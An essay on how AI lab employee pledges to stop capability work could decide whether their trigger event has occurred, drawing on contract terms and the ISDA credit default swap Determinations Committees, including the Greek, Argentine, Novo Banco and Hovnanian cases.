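# Lessons from contract law on deciding whether the trigger of an AI lab employee pledge has occurred

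## Employee pledges that depend on an event, and the contract terms needed to discuss them

A conditional pledge by AI lab employees is a promise to take a stated action, such as stopping work or resigning, if a stated event (the trigger event) occurs. Those who would make such a pledge work at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They would usually stop capability work, which makes the systems more powerful, as opposed to safety work. Employees who have made the pledge, called signers, carry on with their jobs until the trigger event and then act together.

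Commercial contracts also contain promises that depend on an event. A company that agrees to buy another may refuse to complete the purchase if the target suffers serious, lasting harm in the meantime. A bank that sells protection on a borrower's debt pays out if the borrower defaults. Each side could lose a lot of money depending on whether the event has happened, so lawyers and traders have had to work out how to settle disagreements about it. Lab employees would face the same problem, and the published proposals contain almost nothing about it. They would need some way to tell when a pledge has fallen due even if no court would enforce it.

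People who sign a petition, by contrast, ask somebody else, such as a government, to act, and they remain free to keep working.

Employees could also quit without any condition. In *Against SURA* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander argues against "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that people, companies and countries should stop on their own whatever everyone else does. He objects that this gives up a fallback. If no global pause comes, he wants safety-minded companies to be in the lead, so that they can pause together for as long as the lead lasts and spend the time on alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. That plan requires good alignment teams at those companies, and resignations would shrink them. A conditional pledge meets part of this objection, since signers keep their jobs until the event occurs. But if it occurs and rival labs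 carry on, the signers will still have stopped unilaterally.

### Counting signers and judging events

An employee pledge can depend on how many other people have signed it. A researcher who walks out alone loses a salary and probably changes little, but several hundred who walk out together might slow a lab down. Economists call this kind of agreement an assurance contract. Crowdfunding sites use it when they charge backers only if the total reaches the goal. A dominant assurance contract also pays everyone who signed a small amount if too few people sign, so signing is worthwhile even for someone who expects the effort to fail.

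*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, applies the idea to the labs. Each signer would promise to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees at each of the frontier labs sign the same statement. The author leaves both numbers open and wants to survey lab employees first to learn whether any version would attract them. The provisional list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Walking away can be as mild as taking a vacation, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, but it can also mean walking out against company policy, or turning up and refusing to work on anything but safety.

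If the survey went well, a secure website would collect the pledges. Signers would give their real names and prove where they work, and the site would keep the names confidential unless the condition came true. Meanwhile, it would publish a running tally for each lab under a disguised label, for example 27 signers at Org. A, 98 at Org. B and 125 at Org. C. The tally would show outsiders how many researchers would make a personal sacrifice to slow the race, which the author thinks has value even if the walkout never happens. It would also let signers see the walkout approaching and make plans.

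Because of the word "each", the condition holds only when the smallest of the tallies reaches N. If N is 50 in the three-lab illustration, 250 people have signed but the pledge is not triggered, because Org. A is 23 short. The rule protects signers from stopping while a rival lab carries on, but it also gives the least willing lab a veto. The author already doubts how freely researchers at the Chinese labs could take part, and asks whether a worthwhile version exists without them. A commenter raised the same issue about xAI, arguing that the labs behind the leaders were only two to five months back, so a year-long pause would need xAI's people too.

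Even a head count takes some administration. Somebody has to remove signers who change jobs and confirm, without alerting the employer, that each signer works at a given lab. The author concedes that there is probably no way to authenticate a work email address at zero risk. Since the labels hide which lab is which, signers cannot check the tallies and have to trust whoever runs the site. These are clerical problems, though, and two honest people with the same staff lists would arrive at the same number.

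A head count is a flawed trigger because it has no connection to danger. The fiftieth signature may arrive in a quiet week, and a lab may do something alarming when only twelve people have signed. The author's closing questions to readers include whether the condition should take a different form, and what future evidence would make them much more likely to sign. People who answer the second question will mostly name events, such as a lab dropping a safety commitment or a model getting out of its test environment.

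An event of that kind needs an adjudicator, the person or body that decides whether it has occurred. Honest, well-informed people can look at the same facts and disagree, so counting can't settle the question. Fortune (2026) describes a case from that summer in which several outside safety experts believed an incident may have crossed OpenAI's own threshold for "critical" risk, the highest tier in its safety policies. If hundreds of employees had pledged to stop work when a lab crossed its highest threshold, that opinion would have left them arguing over whether the pledge applied, and they would probably have split when they needed to act together.

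Other plans from the same year have no trigger event. In November, *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) suggested a strike of two weeks to a month across all the major labs to demand progress towards a pause, with the organizers choosing the date. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's staff in Britain launched a bid in May for what would be the first union at a frontier lab. By 1 December, a vote was approaching. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), the union would negotiate for 1,200 people in London, and its organizers want a right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds.

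None of these plans names an adjudicator to decide whether an event has occurred, and no known published pledge by lab employees does either. The closest is a passing suggestion, in online discussion of mass resignations, that a third party could rule on whether a lab had crossed a red line. The suggestion leaves open who the third party would be and how it would decide.

### The terms

Contract lawyers have a vocabulary for this.

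A *condition* is an event, not certain to happen, that must happen before someone has to keep a promise. Suppose a couple offers to buy a house on condition that the bank approves their mortgage. If the bank refuses, they haven't broken their promise, because the duty to buy never arose.

*Notice* is the formal message by which one party tells another that an event has occurred or that it is using a right. Contracts often specify the form of the message, the recipient and the deadline. A tenant whose lease requires a month's written notice cannot rely on having mentioned the move to a neighbor. Notice sets the date from which later deadlines are counted, and it commits someone to the claim that the event has happened.

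The *burden of proof* is the rule that decides which side loses if the evidence is not good enough. Suppose an airline loses a suitcase and the passenger says it held an expensive camera, but has no receipt or witness. If the burden is on the passenger, the airline pays nothing for the camera, even though the passenger may be telling the truth. The rule matters most when one side holds all the records, as an AI lab nearly always does for events inside it.

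The *standard of proof* is a separate matter. It is how strong the evidence has to be. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. In sports that use video review, officials overturn the referee's call only if the video clearly shows a mistake. If the replay is unclear, the call stands, even if most people watching think it was wrong.

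Adjudication can fail in two ways. A *false alarm* is a decision that the trigger event occurred when it did not. A *missed trigger* is a decision, or a failure to decide, that leaves a real trigger event without effect. A trigger can be missed without anyone ruling wrongly, if nobody raises the matter or a panel cannot agree.

The choice of a standard of proof sets the balance between the two errors, and simple arithmetic shows how. Let p be the probability, on the evidence available, that the event has occurred. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed trigger. A ruling that the event occurred has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it does harm only if the event did not occur. A ruling that it did not occur has an expected cost of p × M. The first is cheaper than the second when

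p > F / (F + M).

If a missed trigger and a false alarm are equally bad, signers should act once the probability that the trigger has occurred passes 50%, which is the ordinary civil standard. The threshold falls to 10% if a missed trigger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and rises to 75% if a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed trigger.

The formula will not settle the standard for a real pledge, because F differs from signer to signer. The May 2026 proposal lists many things that people who join a walkout could lose, including their job, their income for as long as the walkout lasts, and their professional reputation. A researcher in the United States on an H-1B visa who lost the job would have 60 days to find another sponsor. A colleague with citizenship and ample savings risks much less, and could reasonably walk out on weaker evidence. Signers will also disagree about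 M, because they hold very different views of how dangerous the technology is. If a pledge has a single standard, signers therefore have to agree on a compromise in advance, and those who find it too low or too high will be tempted to follow their own judgment when the time comes.

### Five questions for any adjudicator

All institutions that rule on trigger events must settle the same five points, though their details differ greatly.

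1. Who may raise the matter? Some systems let anyone with a stake ask for a ruling, while others require a named party to give notice, perhaps within a deadline.
2. Who decides? It may be a judge, a committee of people in the same trade, a specialist whom the contract names, or one of the parties.
3. By what test? This covers both the wording of the event and the standard of proof.
4. On what evidence? An adjudicator may be able to order the parties to hand over documents, or may have to make do with newspapers.
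5. What follows from the ruling? Payment or performance may fall due at once, or a losing side may first have a right to appeal.

These questions are easy to answer for the May 2026 pledge. Nobody needs to raise the matter, because the tally is always visible. The website's operator decides whether the condition is met, using a list of verified signers to check whether every lab's count has reached N. Once it is met, the names become public and the signers must stop capability work for K months. Event-based pledges have no such ready answers, so their drafters have to supply them.

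### An invented pledge

A concrete text makes the comparison easier. The following pledge is invented; nobody has published or signed it.

> Five hundred signers at three AI labs will stop capability work for 60 days if any of the three labs uses a model that meets that lab's highest published risk level without the safeguards its policy requires.

The published risk levels come from the labs' safety policies, in which each company sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are and states what protections each level requires. OpenAI's "critical" tier is one such level. An advantage of tying the trigger event to these policies is that the 500 signers only need to agree on whether a lab has followed its own policy, not on how dangerous AI is or what a responsible company would do.

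That still leaves a lot to agree on. The lab writes the policy and can change it, possibly in the week before the event. It also runs many of the tests that place a model at one level or another, so a signer has to know whether "meets" refers to the model's real abilities or to the lab's announcement about them. "Uses" might or might not cover a model that only the lab's own engineers can access. An employer that wanted to avoid a stoppage would try to exploit the ambiguity in these words. And because the trigger is an event at *any* of the three labs, most signers would be stopping work over something that happened at a company where they have never worked, based on evidence that its staff may have no right to share.

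## How the credit default swap committees decide that a default has happened

Traders in credit default swaps have had standing committees to rule on trigger events since 2009. A credit default swap is a contract that pays the buyer if a named borrower suffers a credit event, such as bankruptcy or failure to pay. Suppose a fund owns $10 million of a retailer's bonds and is worried about getting its money back. It buys five years of protection from a bank at 2% a year, or $200,000. If nothing goes wrong, the bank collects $1 million over the five years and pays out nothing. If the retailer goes bankrupt after two years, dealers hold an auction to find out what its bonds are still worth. At an auction price of 40 cents on the dollar, the bank owes the fund the missing 60 cents, or $6 million, and the fund has spent $400,000 on fees. (In practice buyers now pay part of the price up front, but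 the principle is the same.)

Bankruptcy is usually easy to recognize because somebody files papers at a court, but other credit events are harder. A company may miss a payment and blame a technical fault, or a government may ask its lenders to accept less money and call their acceptance voluntary. Whether the $6 million is due then depends on how someone interprets a definition.

### One ruling for the whole market

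Before 2009, the two parties to each swap had to settle between themselves whether a credit event, such as a default, had occurred, and the outcome bound nobody else. The buyer sent the seller a notice that one had occurred, with public information to support it. If the seller disagreed, they argued, and in the worst case they went to court.

This was dangerous for a bank in the middle. Suppose the bank in the example had bought identical protection from an insurer to cover any money it owed the fund. If the bank accepted the fund's notice but the insurer rejected the bank's, the bank would lose $6 million on a pair of trades that it had designed to carry no risk. Large dealers held many thousands of such pairs. The market also had to write new auction terms after every big default and get firms to sign up to them. In addition, regulators wanted more swaps to go through clearing houses, which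 stand between buyers and sellers, and a clearing house can't do that safely if one side's contract pays out and the other's doesn't.

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body that writes the market's standard contracts, responded by creating the Determinations Committees, panels of financial firms that decide for the whole market whether a credit event has occurred. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *DC Rules* (2025) dates the original version of the rules to 1 March 2009. In April of that year, most of the market signed an amendment called the Big Bang Protocol, which wrote the committees' rulings into existing swaps. A ruling binds the parties because they agreed beforehand to accept it. If two parties have already explicitly settled the matter between themselves, a later ruling doesn't undo their agreement.

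Five committees each cover one region: the Americas; Europe, the Middle East and Africa; Japan; the rest of Asia; and Australia and New Zealand. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees say their governing body aims for "timely, accurate and uniform" rulings.

### Who sits on a committee

ISDA's *Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees Rules* (2023) provide for 15 voting seats in each region. Ten go to dealers, the banks that make the market. Eight of these are the eligible dealers with the largest trading volume worldwide, and two are the next largest in the region. The other five seats are for investors, with at least one for a manager of private funds, such as hedge funds, and at least one for a manager of registered funds, such as mutual funds. Each firm with a seat must name an individual who can vote without first checking with head office. Clearing houses and a few reserve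 members can join the discussion but cannot vote.

In practice, some of the seats are empty. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* (2025), which records a vote that July, lists eleven firms: eight dealers (Bank of America, Barclays, BNP Paribas, Citibank, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Deutsche Bank and Mizuho) and three investors (Citadel, Pimco and Elliott). The committee for Australia and New Zealand had ten voters, because Mizuho did not sit on it. An earlier *Determinations Committee Decision*, from October 2020, lists five investors, two more than in July 2025.

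All of these firms trade the swaps they rule on, so they can gain or lose money from their own votes. The next section covers this conflict of interest.

### From question to vote

Any party to a relevant swap, or a clearing house with open positions, can ask for a ruling by sending a request to the committees' secretary. The request must describe the issue in reasonable detail. The secretary publishes it with the supporting documents and the name of the firm that sent it, though since October 2009 firms have also been able to ask anonymously.

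The committee takes up a request only if one voting member agrees to it, or two if the request is anonymous. The secretary keeps those members' names secret. If nobody has agreed by 5 p.m. on the second business day after the secretary notified the members, the request fails, and the secretary also publishes a notice of that. This requirement keeps out frivolous requests and disputes that concern only two firms. Clearing houses can bypass it when they ask about a borrower whose swaps they clear.

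The members may not even discuss whether a credit event has occurred until a majority of them agree that the secretary has received adequate public information about it. Reports in two recognized news sources are enough, and ISDA's standard definitions also accept certain other material, such as court filings. Whoever submits information vouches that it can be published without breaking any law or confidentiality agreement. When the firms vote, they must rely on information that is public or that the committee can publish, although they can also consider their own private discussions.

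ISDA's rules explicitly free committee members from any duty to investigate or to check that the information is true. In effect, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants a credit event declared, because the committee doesn't have to look for more evidence if the published material is thin. The rules set no standard of proof in the sense of a required probability. Each firm reads the evidence and the definition and votes yes or no.

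The deadlines are short. Suppose the secretary notifies the members of the Americas committee on a Monday morning, and by 4 p.m. that day one of them agrees to take up the request. The committee then meets at 11 a.m. on Tuesday and has to vote by 5 p.m. on Thursday. If the first member agrees only at the last possible moment on Wednesday, the meeting is on Friday and the vote is due by the following Tuesday. The members can extend these deadlines only by a supermajority of at least 80% of those voting. Under the standard definitions, a credit event generally counts only if it happened no more than 60 days before the request, so a party that has evidence but waits too long to use it can lose its claim.

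The rules require member firms to attend and vote unless the borrower in question is the firm itself or one of its affiliates. Firms that repeatedly fail to do so can lose their seats.

The number of votes needed depends on the decision:

| Decision | Votes needed | With eleven firms voting |
|---|---|---|
| Take up a request from a named firm | One member | 1 |
| Take up an anonymous request | Two members | 2 |
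| Accept the public information as adequate | Simple majority | 6 |
| Rule that a credit event has or has not occurred | 80% | 9 |
| Fix the date of the credit event | 80% | 9 |
| Dismiss a question or extend the voting deadline | 80% | 9 |
| Hold an auction, where the rules do not already require one | Simple majority | 6 |
| Hold the vote earlier than the rules provide | Unanimity | 11 |

The committee needs 80% of the vote to decide either that a credit event happened or that it didn't. If eight of eleven firms (about 73%) vote that there was no credit event, the committee has failed to decide, and the question goes to external review.

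After the vote, the secretary publishes the result and how each firm voted. Since August 2012, the committees have also published short statements after their meetings. The discussions are confidential until then, and members may not talk about them with each other outside the meetings. Once the committee has ruled, it can reopen the question only if new information emerges, apart from a narrow exception in the standard definitions. If it finds a credit event, the auction usually takes place a little under 30 days after the request.

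### External review

When no answer gets 80% of a committee's votes, a panel of three outsiders decides the question. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Amendment to Section 4 (External Review)* (2020) contains the current procedure.

Each region keeps a list of suitable people, so the committees don't have to search for them in the middle of a dispute. Any ISDA member can nominate someone. A nominee must be a current or retired judge or a senior barrister, or have at least ten years' senior experience in law, business or academia and know a relevant field such as insolvency or credit derivatives. Anyone who has worked for a committee member in the past three years is ineligible. A majority of the committee approves each name and reviews the list every year.

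When a vote falls short, everyone on the list has until 5 p.m. on the next business day to report their availability and any conflict of interest, such as an investment in the borrower. The committee can choose the panel itself, but only unanimously. Otherwise, a supermajority can strike names from the list, and the secretary draws the panel at random from the rest. A randomly drawn panel must include somebody with senior legal experience, and it must also have insolvency expertise if the question is about insolvency. Firms that have just failed to agree about the default are therefore unlikely to be able to choose panelists who favor them.

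The deadlines run from when three reviewers are in place. The secretary convenes a meeting within four business days to arrange the details. Written arguments are due by the seventh day and the decision by the twelfth. The firms on each side choose advocates, who may be outside lawyers. Any ISDA member can submit a brief of up to 20 double-spaced pages. The reviewers also see the documents the committee had, including its legal advice. They hear oral argument only if all three want to, with an hour for each side. They may not speak to one side's advocate without giving the other side a chance to be present.

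The reviewers have to decide whether the committee should have said yes or no, using only the evidence available when it voted. Anything public by then counts as available, even if no committee member had noticed it. If an important new fact emerges during the review, the reviewers can't use it themselves, but they can send the question back to the committee for another vote. A majority of the committee can also take the question back to vote again.

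Finally, each of the three reviewers chooses one of the competing answers as written, and the one that at least two consider the "better answer" wins. The reviewers publish their votes and a written explanation, including any dissent, and their decision automatically becomes the committee's. If they don't decide in time, the process starts again with a new panel.

The size of the committee's majority used to affect how many reviewers it took to overturn its answer. ISDA's *DC Rules July 24 2009 Version* (2009) required all three reviewers to overturn an answer supported by more than 60% but less than 80% of the firms, and two reviewers if support was 60% or lower. With eleven firms, overturning an 8–3 vote would have taken all three reviewers, and overturning a 6–5 vote would have taken two. The 2020 text drops this distinction, so two reviewers can now overturn an 8–3 vote.

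Under the old rule, a large majority counted as evidence that the answer was right. That is reasonable if the voters are well informed and disinterested, but less so if they have money at stake. Under the 2020 version, the outside reviewers decide the question afresh, with no presumption that the event did not happen. The standard form of question still records a tied committee vote as a "No". That mattered when the leading answer had an advantage on review, but the reviewers no longer need to give the "No" any weight.

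### Greece, March 2012

In early 2012 Greece could not repay what it owed. It offered to exchange private investors' bonds for new ones with a face value 53.5% lower. To deal with investors who refused, the Greek parliament passed a law on 23 February that added collective action clauses to the bonds issued under Greek law. These clauses allow a large enough majority of bondholders to impose new terms on all of them. The European Central Bank had swapped its own Greek bonds for new ones that were exempt from the losses.

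Market participants asked the committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa two questions. The first was whether the central bank's exemption had pushed the other bondholders further back in the queue for payment, which could count as a restructuring. The second was whether Greece had reached an agreement with private bondholders that amounted to a restructuring. The committee took up the questions on 29 February and met the next day. It did not lack evidence, because the facts were already public.

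On 1 March the committee unanimously answered no to both questions. A restructuring under ISDA's definitions had to bind all holders of a bond. Greece's exchange offer was still open, and investors could refuse it because Greece had not yet used its power to force the new terms on them. The central bank's bond swap had given the bank better treatment, but it had not changed the legal ranking of anyone else's bonds. The decision baffled many commentators, who asked what credit default swaps were for if Greece's failure to honor its debts in full was not a credit event. The committee noted that the situation was still developing and that its answer did not rule out a credit event later.

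Greece announced on 9 March that investors with 85.8% of the Greek-law bonds, about €152 billion out of €177 billion, had accepted the offer. The government would use the collective action clauses on the rest, so investors who had refused would now take the same losses as those who had agreed. This changed the facts before the committee, which met again that day and found, unanimously once more, that a restructuring credit event had occurred.

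Because both votes were unanimous, there was no external review. An auction on 19 March valued the bonds at 21.5 cents on the dollar, so sellers owed 78.5 cents per dollar of protection. Across the market, they paid about $2.5 billion on roughly $3.2 billion of net protection.

The two rulings are consistent because they applied the same definition to different facts, and the committee was right to wait if the definition is read literally. The eight-day delay did little harm, because buyers of protection still received their money. They were somewhat lucky with the amount, though. Greece had replaced most of the old bonds before the auction, so the auction had to price the new ones, which happened to trade low enough to give buyers roughly the compensation they expected. ISDA changed its definitions in 2014 partly to avoid relying on such luck. A committee can be right about whether a trigger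 has occurred and still leave people with the wrong remedy if the contract's drafters haven't thought through what should happen next.

### The changes proposed in 2026

Since July 2025 a separate Governance Committee has been able to change the rules after consulting the market for at least 30 days, according to Mondo Visione, a financial news site. In March 2026 the law firm Linklaters drafted three changes for the committee.

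Linklaters' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026) would remove the need for a member to agree to take up a question when the borrower's swaps go through a clearing house or form part of an index. The CDS Governance Committee (2025) recorded in its December minutes that market participants had asked for automatic acceptance to save time. Linklaters was concerned that members would have too little time to prepare, and ISDA promised safeguards against abuse. The change would apply only when the committee isn't already discussing a related question. A supermajority could still dismiss a question for stated reasons, such as that it lacked information or came too early. The second reason would fit the first Greek questions quite well.

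At present, a committee can decide a question worth billions of dollars and publish little beyond the result and the votes. Under the draft, a committee would also try to publish the key factors behind each ruling, especially when the issue is new, but only if a majority approved. The published account wouldn't attribute opinions to particular firms, and it would leave out dissenting views unless the voting members unanimously agreed to include them. External reviewers already have to disclose what the losing side thought.

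The remaining change would let a committee alter certain rules during a live case. The 2025 reform took away the committees' power to amend the rules, and the CDS Governance Committee (2026) discussed the resulting "gap" in February. The draft would restore some of that power, for procedural matters and for others where a quick fix would serve the market. The committee would need 80% both to decide that the matter qualified and to adopt the change, normally after about a week of public comment. The change would apply only to that case. This is useful if a deadline turns out to be unworkable, but a committee that can rewrite its rules during a dispute can also change them to reach the answer it prefers, and one of the permitted grounds, "in the general interest of the market", is broad.

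There is no known announcement that any of the three amendments has come into force. The comment period ran until 30 May 2026, and in late October the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' page still showed the amendments as drafts.

The CDS Governance Committee has also been looking at the evidence rules. Its *Agenda* (2026) for February listed private information and a faster route to external review, and its *Agenda* for April listed private or confidential information again. The Determinations Committees themselves had raised the supply of public information as a possible area for reform in January 2024. The people who run the system are therefore not sure that public evidence is enough, even in a market where borrowers publish accounts and courts publish filings.

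### What a pledge could use

A pledge could also have a standing body. The committees fill their seats and approve their outside reviewers before a question arises, and signers could do the same on the day the pledge opens. They could also publish the names so that people know whose judgment they are agreeing to follow. If signers wait until something alarming happens to appoint an adjudicator, they will already know which answer they want, and every candidate will have given an opinion.

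A single ruling that covers every signer would deal with a risk much like the one faced by the bank in the middle. A researcher who decides alone that the trigger event has occurred may stop work and then find that most colleagues read the pledge differently, which is likely given the invented pledge's loose wording. With a common ruling, signers would at least know what the others had been told. The Greek case also shows that a common ruling works best when the body issuing it answers a narrow question. The committee did not have to decide how bad the Greek crisis was, and a pledge panel's task would be similarly narrow if the trigger were tied to a lab's own policy.

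The rules on who can submit a question would work for a pledge with little change. Any signer could submit one, and anonymity would matter even more to an employee than to a hedge fund. Requiring two panel members to take up an anonymous question, but only one to take up a question from a named signer, would help prevent misuse with little extra work.

Fixed deadlines would keep an adjudicator from missing a trigger by putting off a hard question. A clear case could take three or four days. A contested one would take about a month, including the committee's vote, the selection of reviewers and the reviewers' 12 business days. Bondholders can tolerate that delay because they receive the same money in the end. The delay is harder to accept when the trigger is the use of a dangerous model, because the harm may occur during that month. Drafters could shorten the timetable, but the reviewers would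 then have less time to understand technical evidence.

The public information requirement is the most awkward part to copy. It helps employees, because nobody has to hand confidential documents to the panel and every signer can read the evidence before giving up a salary because of it. Under rules like ISDA's, an engineer could submit an internal memo only by vouching that no confidentiality agreement prevented it, but two newspaper reports about the same memo would probably be enough. However, a retailer's bankruptcy leaves a public record, while a lab's internal use of a model may leave none. A rule that accepts only public evidence would then miss triggers and give the lab a further reason to keep quiet. Drafters can reduce the problem by choosing a trigger event that is itself public, such as a lab's announcement that a model has reached its highest risk level or a published finding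 by an outside evaluator. The pledge would then no longer cover an event that the lab manages to conceal.

Referring close votes to reviewers would guard against deadlock. If a panel split 7–4 under an 80% rule and there were no referral, signers would have no answer, and most would presumably carry on working. Three reviewers who must choose between yes and no would always reach a decision. Signers would still need to agree on what "better answer" means for them. For a swap, it can mean the more convincing reading of a contract. But signers who fear a missed trigger much more than a false alarm would want a yes on weaker evidence, and they would have to write that into the pledge.

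## Conflicts of interest and engineered defaults in the credit default swap market

A bank that votes on a Determinations Committee about whether a borrower has defaulted may owe millions of dollars if the committee finds a default. The committees' designers knew this when they gave the dealers' seats to the banks that trade the most.

Athanassios Diplas, who helped set up the committees while at Deutsche Bank, told Bloomberg that the designers had considered conflicts of interest but cared most about having people who knew the product (the NZ Herald carried the investigation in 2015). ISDA replied that firms familiar with the documents can rule quickly, and that buyers of protection can't wait months to learn whether it works.

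ISDA also says that dealers and investors check each other. After a commentator likened the committees to a cartel, ISDA pointed to the 80% rule in *To the market's credit, there is no evidence* (2012). Under that rule, the ten dealers on a full committee need at least two investors to agree with them. ISDA's other safeguard is that firms' votes are published, so anyone can compare them with the evidence and the definition.

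These safeguards are weaker than they sound. Although dealers and investors are different kinds of firm, both may have sold protection on the same borrower, leaving nobody to represent the buyers in the decision. The public can see a firm's vote, but only regulators can also see its position in the contracts. The legal scholar Dan Awrey objected that the dealers who adjudicate the contracts are also parties to them. They might vote for whichever answer pays them, or trade votes across cases.

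ISDA commissioned Linklaters to examine the system, and Linklaters published its findings in *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024). It interviewed five regulators, and most said their main concern was conflicts of interest. They added that no one should take their failure to intervene as approval.

Since 2016 each member firm has had to keep written policies on conflicts, and the people who vote are now always lawyers. But the rules still allow those lawyers to know whether their firm will gain or lose from the decision, and allow the trading desk to argue its case to them. Some firms set stricter limits. The committees' secretary doesn't check whether firms follow their policies. One regulator reminded Linklaters that the banks that rigged LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, also had conflict policies.

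### Argentina, 2014

The hedge fund Elliott had a seat on the committee when Argentina missed a bond payment in July 2014. An Elliott affiliate owned Argentine bonds left over from the country's 2001 default. It had refused the reduced payment that most creditors accepted and had sued in New York, where the court ordered Argentina not to pay those creditors unless it also paid the ones who had refused. Argentina wouldn't do that, so the money it had sent for the creditors who accepted was still stuck at a bank when the grace period ended on 30 July.

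The next day, someone requested a ruling on whether the missed payment was a default. According to the Bloomberg investigation, buyers of protection, including Elliott, would together receive as much as $532 million if the ruling was yes. Elliott had also won the court order that blocked the payment, and it would vote on the ruling.

Elliott's representative asked to sit out the vote. People with direct knowledge of the matter told Bloomberg that no member had ever made such a request. The rules did not allow it, and on 1 August Elliott and every other firm voted yes.

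Argentina had plainly missed the payment, and the yes side would have won easily without Elliott's vote. The committee had more room for judgment in its next decision, which was which bonds would go into the auction that set the size of the payout. Including some cheap yen bonds would make sellers of protection pay more. Only the investment manager Pimco voted against including them, and it lost. A Pimco fund with $95.5 billion in assets had sold protection on an index that included Argentina. Pimco declined to comment, and it may have had a good legal argument.

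So two firms voted in line with their interests, and neither changed the result. A high voting threshold protects well against a single conflicted firm but much less well when several firms share an interest, because any three of eleven voters can block a decision and send the question to outside reviewers.

### Novo Banco, 2015 and 2016

Novo Banco was the healthy part of Banco Espírito Santo, a Portuguese bank that collapsed in 2014. On 29 December 2015 the Bank of Portugal moved five of Novo Banco's senior bonds, with a face value of about €2 billion, back to the failed bank. Investors still owned bonds that promised the same payments, but the debtor could no longer make them. Pimco and BlackRock were among the large holders that lost money.

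ISDA's 2014 definitions contain a credit event for government action against a borrower's debts, such as a forced cut or delay in a bond's payments, or a forced transfer of the bond to a new owner. The Bank of Portugal had changed the debtor but not the owners or the promised amounts. Buyers of protection could argue that this had the same effect as a cut. Sellers could answer that the drafters had listed the measures they meant, and that a change of debtor wasn't among them.

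Conflicts of interest are most dangerous in a case like Novo Banco, where a firm can find a respectable argument for whichever answer makes it money. Argentina's missed payment didn't leave room for arguments on both sides. Still, Novo Banco is poor evidence that a conflict ever decided a ruling. Bloomberg counted two external reviews in the committees' first six years and Linklaters counted four by April 2024, but neither named the cases, so we can't tell from their counts whether Novo Banco was one of them.

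### Whether votes follow positions

No known study has compared the committees' votes with the positions of the firms that cast them. The voting record alone reveals little. By 2012 the committees had considered more than 900 questions and decided about 96% of them unanimously, according to figures DerivSource published, which leaves roughly 36 split votes to study. ISDA (2012) reported that in the same period the committees had ruled on 83 possible credit events and found that 63 had occurred.

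Votes may be unanimous partly because many cases are easy. But people familiar with the deliberations told Bloomberg that an ISDA official often took an informal poll before the real vote, which let members join the majority and avoid an external review. Some people Linklaters interviewed said that firms disliked voting in the minority because others in the market had accused past dissenters of voting for profit. Suspicion of bias may therefore discourage honest dissent, leaving researchers with fewer of the split votes they would need to detect bias.

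The nearest evidence comes from the expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new drugs. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* tests whether members with financial ties to drug companies are more likely to vote for approval. They are slightly more likely to under the agency's own narrow definition of a conflict, but significantly less likely to under a broader one. Members' expertise and other characteristics explain their votes better than conflicts do. An earlier version, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, also examines a law that in effect excluded members with conflicts, and finds that average expertise then fell sharply. A drug adviser's ties to a company are looser than a swap dealer's stake in a payout, so the weak effect of conflicts on votes may not carry over to swap dealers, but the loss of expertise from excluding people with conflicts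 probably does.

### Hovnanian: a default made to order

Neutral judges would not have solved the problem that arose at Hovnanian, a homebuilder in New Jersey. GSO Capital Partners, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, had bought protection on Hovnanian's debt. The company was able to pay its creditors, so GSO was on course to lose its fees. In late December 2017 the two struck a deal:

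1. GSO agreed to refinance some of Hovnanian's debt and lend it new money on better terms than the company could get elsewhere.
2. As part of the refinancing, a Hovnanian subsidiary acquired $26 million of Hovnanian's own 8% bonds.
3. Hovnanian agreed not to pay the interest due on those bonds on 1 May 2018. Half a year's interest at 8% on $26 million is $1.04 million, just above the $1 million minimum for a failure to pay. The only unpaid creditor would be Hovnanian's own subsidiary.
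4. Hovnanian issued new bonds that paid only 5% and ran until 2040. Investors would pay far less than face value for such bonds, and the cheapest eligible bond largely determines the price in a swap auction.

The last step mattered as much as the missed payment. Suppose GSO held $100 million of protection and Hovnanian's ordinary bonds traded at 95 cents on the dollar. A default would pay GSO only $5 million, but $50 million if the 2040 bonds traded at 50 cents.

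The money would come from firms that had sold protection. One of them, the hedge fund Solus, sued in January 2018. The judge refused to halt the deal because Solus could recover its losses in damages if it won. In April the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives, warned that manufactured credit events might be market manipulation. Hovnanian skipped the payment on 1 May anyway, which started a 30-day grace period. At the end of the month GSO and Solus settled, and Hovnanian paid the interest just before the grace period ended, so the swaps did not pay out.

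If the grace period had expired, Hovnanian would have owed more than $1 million and not paid it, so an honest committee that read the definition literally would have had to find a credit event. A similar arrangement had worked in 2013, when GSO lent money to Codere, a Spanish gambling company. Codere then paid its bondholders two days late, and the committee ruled that it had defaulted.

### The 2019 definitions

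ISDA responded in July 2019 with a supplement to its definitions. A missed payment now counts as a failure to pay only if it directly or indirectly results from, or results in, a deterioration in the borrower's creditworthiness or financial condition. The supplement also limits how far a company can inflate a payout by issuing bonds well below face value. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees amended their own rules to match in January 2020.

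Hovnanian's plan would probably fail this test. The company had the money, and skipping a payment to its own subsidiary would hardly have damaged its finances. The test is harder to apply to a company in real difficulty. If an investor pays such a company to default a month before it would have run out of cash, the default results partly from the deal and partly from the company's weakness.

The committee used to need only the payment record, but now it may have to decide why a company didn't pay. This makes it harder to stage a default, but it also gives committee firms with positions in the swaps more room to reach the answer they prefer. The supplement doesn't prevent a seller of protection from lending a borrower enough to avoid default, or a borrower from moving its debts to another company so that the swaps cover nothing.

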